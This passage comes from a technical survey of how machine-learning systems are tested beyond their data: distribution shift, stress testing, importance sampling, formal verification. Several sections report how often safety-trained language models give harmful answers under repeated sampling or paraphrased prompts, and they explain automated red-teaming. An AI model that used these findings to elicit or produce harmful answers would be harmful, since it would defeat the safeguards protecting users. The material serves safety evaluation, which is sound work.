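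Most models did worse on the new distribution, but the drop was predictable from the line. Miller and colleagues first converted accuracies to the probit scale, which counts standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 84% is about 1, 97.7% is about 2 and 99.87% is about 3. In one of their simulations, the new score on this scale was about 0.7 times the old one. An accuracy of 99.9% would then become about 98.5%, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

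To draw such a line, someone has to test many models on labelled data from the new distribution. A company could then predict its own model's score in snow from other models' scores in snow, but it could not do so for conditions in which nobody has tested any models. It would also have to extend the line to very high accuracies, where a small error in the fit can multiply the predicted failure rate.

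This regularity is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that reruns with nearly equal scores can differ on distorted photographs. A line through models with accuracies from 50% to 95% can fit very well overall without showing which of two models that both score 75.9% will do better on the new distribution.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They model two classes as clouds of points in many dimensions and treat the new distribution as a shift of these clouds in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever a simple classifier relies on, so the shift affects all such classifiers in a similar way. The deviation from the line shrinks as the square root of the number of dimensions grows. But the proof holds only if the shift is independent of the model. If someone chooses the shift knowing the models, the line can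 disappear.

It can also disappear if the shift changes how the input values vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, and 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction.

Their clearest exception was tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

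### When better test scores go with worse results

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the same tissue samples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. Among versions of the same network, a higher score at familiar hospitals often went with a lower score at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell.

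This can happen when models rely on a feature that helps in one distribution and misleads in the other, like the ink marks in the skin-cancer photographs. A developer who picks the model with the best ordinary score will then pick one that relies heavily on that feature.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. They think earlier studies missed these patterns by comparing too narrow a selection of models. When they kept only the models with the longest training and put all ten networks in one plot, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own data too.

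Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between ordinary test scores and scores on a new distribution. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. With correct labels, networks with better ordinary scores also scored better on the new distribution. When the researchers corrupted labels at random with a probability of one half and trained networks until they had memorised every label, those with better ordinary scores tended to score worse on the new distribution. The relationship was still positive, but weaker, among networks whose training stopped before they had memorised every label.

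To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details irrelevant to the task, since the relevant features point to a different answer. The braking model might memorise a mislabelled scene by a shop sign in the background. Such details do little harm on familiar streets but can change completely elsewhere. In a simplified linear setting, Sanyal and colleagues found that with more training data, ordinary accuracy rose, but the number of wrong labels to memorise also grew and accuracy on the new distribution fell.

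A positive correlation across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one within part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all 71,433 X-rays, the correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86. The researchers searched for a subset with a low correlation and found 55,000 X-rays on which it was −0.60.

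A subset with more than three quarters of the images can have the opposite trend to the whole. Suppose model X scores 80% on the subset and 50% on the remaining images, while model Y scores 78% and 70%. Y is better overall, by about 76% to 73%, even though X is better on the subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on models they had not used in the search, because a search through enough subsets might always turn up an inverse pattern. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was only weakly positive in the images misclassified most often. In a dataset of photos, paintings and sketches, they found an inverse pattern in only 6% to 8% of the images. It is still unclear how often a real deployment would resemble such a subset. But the X-ray subset had some medical meaning, since models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining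 of the lungs.

The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more common than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on misleading features. Under these conditions, there should be no strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they probably lack the most harmful shifts.

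Success on one new distribution also does not reliably predict success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. One set of models scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then checked whether models that did better on one dataset than their ordinary scores predicted also did so on the others. Sometimes they did and sometimes they did worse than predicted, depending on the model. The study did not include larger models, and all the datasets concern the same task. A supposedly new dataset may also not be new to the model. Training data from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may include it, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann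 and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

### How suddenly performance falls

Lohn disputes the common description of neural networks as brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break down outside them. The networks he considered failed far more often than safety standards allow even within their limits, and their performance usually fell off gradually outside those limits.

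Lohn took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and degraded them in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of the picture, each at ten strengths. He ran five standard image networks on the degraded images without retraining them. The performance curves had different shapes, and some dropped faster than others, but the networks rarely stopped working suddenly. Many small patches, which Lohn likens to snow, reduced performance more than one large patch covering the same area.

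He also cites published results for a speech recognition system, Deep Speech 2. For American and Canadian speakers, the system got 7.9% of words wrong and human transcribers got 4.9% wrong. For Indian speakers, the error rates were 22.9% for the system and 22.2% for humans. With real background noise, they were 21.6% and 11.8%. Lohn points out that the training data may have included similar accents and noise, so these recordings may not have been entirely new to the system.

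If performance declines gradually, results under light and moderate snow give testers some idea of what to expect in heavy snow. But Lohn's curves are averages over 1,000 photographs. They can fall smoothly even though the answer for each photograph flips from right to wrong at some point. An average can also hide much worse performance on one kind of object, such as buses in the snow tests of object detectors. The decline may not always be gradual. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the performance of language models can drop abruptly under severe shifts, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

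### Causal theories in other industries

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that safety tests for cars and drugs work because a causal theory connects the test to later use. Regulators crash cars at around 50 km/h. By Newton's second law, a smaller deceleration means a smaller force, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Drug regulators select trial patients by traits such as body weight, which pharmacology links to a dose's effect. Regulators have no comparable theory of which input features matter to a neural network, so they cannot know which test inputs represent future ones.

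Stanovsky and colleagues describe a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In their short imaginary test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that refuses any request containing the word would get a perfect score, but it would answer a request for bomb-making instructions that did not contain it. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates a model's future behaviour.

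That conclusion is too strong. If the test requests were a random sample of what children say to the toy, the zero-failure bound would apply without any theory of how the toy works. The "help" rule would fail as soon as the sample included a dangerous request without that word. A density ratio also extends the bound to other distributions that overlap with the test, which requires comparing inputs but not explaining the model. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep changing their models until they pass, and so fit the quirks of the benchmark. Testing on a fresh sample solves this problem.

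Drug regulation also depends on sampling more than the argument by Stanovsky and colleagues suggests. They acknowledge that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. They also describe thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. American regulators responded by requiring more rigorous trials and stricter safety tests, which mainly provide more data.

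The argument is much more convincing for regions without data. Accuracy on the line is an observed pattern, and no one can reliably predict which shifts will preserve it. Lohn's curves are closer to the crash test, since a network that performs well under heavy blur will usually perform well under light blur. But the curves do not carry over from one kind of degradation to another. In his experiments, one pair of networks held up comparatively well against changes in brightness, and a different pair against noise.

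Regulators test cars separately for side impacts because a frontal crash at 50 km/h does not show how well a car protects its passengers from one. Engineers can tell from physics that they need the second test. But when an AI braking model does well in fog, nobody knows whether it will also do well in snow until someone tests it there.

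## Searching for failures with chosen inputs

A tester who can query a model can choose its inputs instead of waiting for the right scene to turn up in a random sample. The company can film a snowy street in Norway, or render one in a simulator, and see whether the model brakes. The test produces a real output for a kind of input that the data doesn't cover. If the model doesn't brake, that one scene proves that it can fail in snow.

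A success on a chosen scene proves much less than a failure does. The zero-failure bound applies to snowy scenes that the company draws at random from Norwegian traffic, but not to scenes that an engineer or a search program picks, because nobody knows what share of the traffic resembles them.

### What the tester has to supply

The tester needs realistic examples of the conditions in question. Simulators can produce snow easily, but a model may fail on artificial snow because of how the simulator draws the flakes, or handle it well but fail on real slush. Simulated people can be unrealistic too. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews programs that search for failures in cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines. In one of the driving studies it cites, the researchers penalised simulated drivers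 for breaking traffic laws. Without such limits, a search may return mostly crashes that no car could have avoided.

The search also requires a way to tell whether the model behaved correctly. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement. Developers often use a second model for this, which may be unreliable on unusual answers.

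The tester also needs some idea of which conditions might cause failures. A program can try thousands of combinations of snow depth and sunlight, but only if someone has built snow into the simulator.

### Why a clean search is not a bound

Suppose that d numbers describe a scene, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the depth of the snow, the height of the sun, the pedestrian's speed and so on. The possible scenes then form a cube with d dimensions. If the tester divides each side into ten parts, the cube has 10^d cells, and a search that tries one scene per cell soon becomes impossible:

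| Numbers describing a scene | Cells with sides of 0.1 | Cells with sides of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 10 trillion |
| 3,072 (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) | 10^3,072 | about 10^3,997 |

Text is at least as hard to search. Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the number of possible ten-token sequences at about 10^47 for GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

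Even a test in every cell would not exclude a failure somewhere between the tested points. To conclude anything about those gaps, the tester has to assume that the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. A *Lipschitz constant* makes this assumption precise by limiting how fast an output can change. Let g be a safety score that is positive when the model behaves correctly and negative when it fails. If K is a Lipschitz constant for g, then for any two inputs x and x′,

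|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K × (distance between x and x′).

If distance is the largest difference in any of the d numbers, and the tester tries the centre of every cell with sides of 0.1, then no point in the cube is more than 0.05 from a tested one. If K is 8, the score can drop by at most 0.4 over that distance, so if every tested score is above 0.4, the model doesn't fail anywhere in the cube. This result is stronger than a sampling bound because it holds for every distribution of scenes. But if K is 16, the cells have to be half as wide, which takes 2^d times as many tests.

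The tester has to derive K from the weights or the design of the system, because queries alone cannot establish it. The steepest change between tested points shows only that K is at least that large, and the score may change faster somewhere else. The decision whether to brake cannot serve as the score, because it jumps from one value to the other.

Corso and colleagues describe a related measure, called *dispersion*, of how thoroughly a search has covered the possible scenarios. It is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. If K is known, the tester can rule out failures when every tested score exceeds K times the dispersion. But dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, so some researchers instead use the average gap around the points of a grid. The result then depends on how fine the grid is.

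### Searching in a simulator

Search programs avoid trying every cell by using each result to choose the next test. In the setting that Corso and colleagues describe, the system runs in a simulator while the program controls *disturbances*, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian. A cost function measures how close each run came to failure. For collisions, a common choice is the shortest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run. A simple search then works like this:

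1. The program runs a scenario in which the car stops 3 metres from the pedestrian.
2. It changes the disturbances slightly and runs the scenario again. If the car now stops after 2.2 metres of clearance, it keeps the change.
3. It repeats this until the car hits the pedestrian or the computing budget runs out.

Such a search can get stuck where every small change makes the scenario safer, even though a very different scenario would cause a crash. To avoid this, some programs occasionally accept a safer scenario or combine parts of several dangerous ones. Others use *reinforcement learning*, in which a second model learns by trial and error which disturbance to apply next.

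A search for any failure may turn up one that would practically never happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest failure instead. It needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, and gives a run of T steps the score

ln p(x₁) + … + ln p(x_T) − (a large penalty if the run ends without a failure),

where p(x₁) is the probability of the disturbance at the first step. Say one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires one with a probability of 0.01 and two with 0.9. Their scores are about −6.9 and −4.8. The search prefers the second crash, which is about eight times as probable.

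Researchers have used the method to test driverless cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), it can find failures without simplifying the scenario. A version in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) needs no access to the simulator's internal workings and covers a range of starting conditions.

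Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures and ranks them by probability, but it doesn't estimate how often the system fails. If a thousand different crashes each have a probability of one in a million, the total probability of a crash is one in a thousand, yet the search might report only one of them. If it finds no crashes, the system may be safe or the search may have got stuck. Kaur's analysis of failed attacks implies that a search that finds nothing is informative only to the extent that it would have found failures in an unsafe system.

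### From failures to a failure rate

*Importance sampling* can turn a search for failures into an estimate of their probability. It uses the same weighted average as the earlier correction for Norwegian roads, but here the tester chooses a test distribution that produces many failures. If the tester wants to know the failure rate under a distribution p and draws the test inputs from a distribution q, a failure on an input x has the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

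Suppose heavy snow at dusk makes up one scene in 10,000 in deployment, and the tester makes it half of a test of 1,000 scenes. Each such scene has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the model fails on 100 of them and on no others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000. Estimates from repeated tests would typically vary by about 10%, if the model never fails in other conditions. Random sampling from deployment would need about 5.6 million scenes for the same precision.

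But the test included only about 500 ordinary scenes, each with a weight of nearly 2. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate about a hundredfold. Even with no failures in 500 scenes, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary conditions, 300 times the estimate. The estimate of one in 50,000 is therefore credible only if the tester has other evidence that the model works in ordinary conditions.

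If q rarely produces some of the failures that matter under p, most tests will miss them and give an estimate that is far too low, a problem Yang and colleagues call *under-coverage*. Corso and colleagues note that the ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. This q would give an exact estimate, but constructing it requires knowing the failure rate that the tester is trying to find.

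The distribution p still determines what the estimate measures. If p describes the snowless region, snowy scenes have a weight of zero, so failures in snow add nothing to the estimate, however many the tester finds.

### Rare answers to a single question

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how often this happens. They put the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. The table compares one answer per request, in which the model always chose the likeliest token, with 10,000 random answers per request:

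| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one for about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made such mistakes less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

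Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers. They altered each model's internal signals so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. When the probability of a harmful answer was about one in 10,000, 500 answers from the altered model were enough, whereas 500 from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

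Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model's weights for each event. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. Precision was still modest. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The larger of the two models they tested had only 2.6 billion weights, because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

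Both methods require access to the weights, and both estimate a probability under a stated distribution, which covers only the possible answers to one prompt. The result may not hold even for a paraphrase of that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one of the paraphrases it was 19%. Direct sampling of 10,000 answers can't confirm a figure as low as one in a million. Even so, the difference shows that it is risky to assume a language model treats similar questions similarly.

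### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A company that tests 1,000 questions may receive a million in use, and some of those will be riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to extrapolate:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
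3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, one of which produces such a line.

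Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 10^−4 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to 2.25 for 10,000 questions and 1.69 for 100,000. These exponents give forecast risks of about 0.6% and 2%.

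Jones and colleagues tried this with questions that a language model had written to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific output, which is easier to measure than harmful answers in general.

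They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all questions, which can be high even if no single question is very risky. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a similar calculation. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

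1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of questions exceed a given risk, for example, there is a 95% chance that a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They split the requests at random, so most of the original questions probably had paraphrases in both parts.

These forecasts estimate probabilities and extend to questions nobody has tested. But both methods assume that the new questions come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so the forecasts don't extend to a region without data. Jones and colleagues also point out that attackers may change their questions in response to the model's answers.

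### Searching over prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate probabilities over prompts without access to the weights of the model under test. They used a small language model to define a distribution of short artificial prompts, and measured how often other models responded with extremely long outputs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, the procedure went as follows:

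1. They drew 1,000 prompts at random. The longest tenth of the outputs had at least 878 tokens.
2. By varying the prompts behind those outputs, they built a new set in which every output had at least 878 tokens. A tenth of these reached 1,719.
3. They repeated the step from 1,719 tokens, and a tenth reached 8,118.
4. In the final set, where every output had at least 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000.

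The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such output.

The result depends heavily on the distribution of prompts. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimated probability was 54.5% with prompts built from that model and 0.93% with prompts built from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, which suggests they were unlike ordinary questions.

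*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that takes its inputs from real use. Testers remove identifying details from recent conversations and have the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses estimates how often the model will misbehave after release, if users keep asking similar things. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, which can examine situations that are rare in ordinary conversations.

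In automated red-teaming, one model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The first model then uses the scores to write better prompts. This finds failures, often many, but the share of prompts that cause failures is not the failure rate in use, because the search keeps moving towards such prompts. Jones and colleagues add that the search may find failures too rare to matter and miss others because it tried the wrong kind of input.

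Forecasts can help red-teamers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choices based on the forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were right 79% of the time.

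### Do coverage measures find the gaps?

Programmers often check what share of a program's code their tests have run. A similar measure for neural networks, *neuron coverage*, is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A system called DeepXplore introduced it in 2017, and researchers have since proposed many variants.

In the toy network with one free weight, inputs from the data never activate the unit h₂, so coverage stays at 50%, and a tester would have good reason to look for inputs that do activate it. But the single input (0.9, 0.3) activates both units, so one test brings coverage to 100% even though the output at (1, 1) could still be almost anything.

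Real networks reach full coverage nearly as easily. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and reports that there were still more failures to find. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares seven coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed. After testing 210 combinations of models, datasets, measures and test sizes, it concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

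A later measure, called NLC, is calculated from how much the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduced NLC, reports that it rises with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that NLC measures coverage at all. If two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing has reduced the coverage. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when to stop testing.

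Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than inputs with meaningless noise, which suggests that the measures respond to novelty rather than faults. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, succeeding in 26 of 33 cases by one definition of variety and 30 of 33 by another. Using coverage to guide the search produced only a few per cent more failures.

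Testers can also measure coverage over combinations of conditions. If the company lists ten conditions, such as weather, light and type of road, with four options each, there are about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of options, such as snow with darkness. Kim and colleagues mention a measure that applies this idea to features a network extracts from its inputs and correlates strongly with fault detection. Covering combinations is more promising than counting active units, because it makes testers try combinations they might not have thought of. It still depends on the list of conditions. If the weather options were only sun, cloud, rain and fog, the company could cover every combination without testing a snowy scene.

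## Proving properties over whole input regions

However many inputs a tester tries, there are always others in between. *Formal verification* uses the model's weights to prove that the model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof does not depend on how often an input occurs, so it also holds where there are no data. The earlier calculation with a Lipschitz constant was a simple proof of this kind.

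The *input set* might be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The *property* is a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set, such as never exceeding 2. A *verifier* is a program that proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a *counterexample*), or stops without an answer. A verifier is *sound* if the answers it gives are always correct, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A program that tested a million random inputs and then reported the property as proved would be unsound, because an untested input might violate it.

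### Bounds on the toy network

The toy network with one free weight shows how such a proof works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ + w × h₂

Its data cover only inputs up to 0.5, where w makes no difference. Suppose that w is 1 and we want to know how large the output can get when both inputs range from 0 to 1. *Interval bound propagation* works this out one layer at a time:

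1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that the output never exceeds 2 in the square, although three quarters of the square contain no data. The true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units separately and so allows for both reaching 1 at once, when in fact h₁ can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0 and h₂ only if x₂ is 1. The method is sound but not complete, so it could not prove that the output stays below 1.2, even though this is true.

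Splitting the input set tightens the bound. Suppose we cut the square into k strips of equal width along x₂. In the strip that starts at x₂ = a, h₁ is at most 1 − a and h₂ is at most a + 1/k, so the output is at most 1 + 1/k:

| Strips | Proved upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

Ten strips are enough to prove that the output stays below 1.2.

Now suppose w is 50. The training loss and held-out test results stay the same. For the whole square, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 51, though the output may never get that high. But in the corner where both inputs are at least 0.9, h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1 and h₁ between 0 and 0.1. The output there lies between 40 and 50.1, so we know without running the network that every input in the corner violates the limit of 2.

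The proof doesn't establish the correct output in the corner. With w = 1, the network stays within the limit of 2, but its output of 1 at (1, 1) may still be wrong.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The exact maximum of the toy network can be found by going through cases. Each ReLU unit is either active (its sum is positive) or inactive (its output is zero), and in each case the network's output is a simple formula:

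| h₁ | h₂ | Output with w = 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

This method is both sound and complete, but it may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

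Their verifier, also called Reluplex, is designed to avoid checking most of the cases. It treats the values before and after a ReLU as two separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent. The program searches for values that would violate the property and repairs inconsistencies as it goes. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same unit five times. It often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

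Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". Earlier verifiers could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

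Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This took just under eight hours in total. Another property, which concerned a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. For one network, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table of correct advice it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

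These proofs cover every combination of the five numbers within the stated ranges, including combinations that never appeared in training. But Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so in practice its soundness depends on the rounding errors staying small.

### Faster verifiers

The most successful verifiers today combine splitting with better bounds than plain intervals. One of them, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit by straight-line functions of the inputs. If a sum z lies between −1 and 1, for example, then ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. For the toy network, this gives

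h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the upper limit is 1.5 instead of 2, without any splitting. The program adjusts the lines to make the bounds as tight as it can (the α part). When it splits a unit into active and inactive cases, it uses the split to tighten the bounds further (the β part). These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

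Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. A year later there were eleven, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of the results:

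| Networks | Weights | Input set in each problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | All allowed values of two to six measurements | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of a photo | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to a photo | 177 of 200 |
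| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a photo | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 of the colour range | 123 of 200 |

Some ACAS Xu verification problems originally took days or were never finished. Three verifiers have since solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

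The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their calculations are harder to bound with straight lines. The organisers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed the problems that a simple verifier could already solve. For the traffic sign classifiers, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no verifier proved that any sign was safe from the stated changes.

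A verifier is a program and can have bugs. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but most problems with known counterexamples had been removed beforehand, so a false proof would have been hard to detect. The same tool gave ten results elsewhere that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers would like verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

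### Cost, properties and input sets

Most of the competition's image problems cover only a tiny region of inputs around one photo, so the VGG16 result does not show that we can prove much about how a large network behaves in snow. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the task is to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In a larger region, more units could be either active or inactive, so there are more cases to check.

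Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained for this purpose. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 of the colour range. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, with a proof for 35.5%. Both networks fall far short of what a braking system would need.

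Someone also has to write down the property, which is not easy even for a network with five inputs. One of the ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice, so the error was in the property. For a language model, a property such as "never gives harmful advice" is much harder to express mathematically, since whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next.

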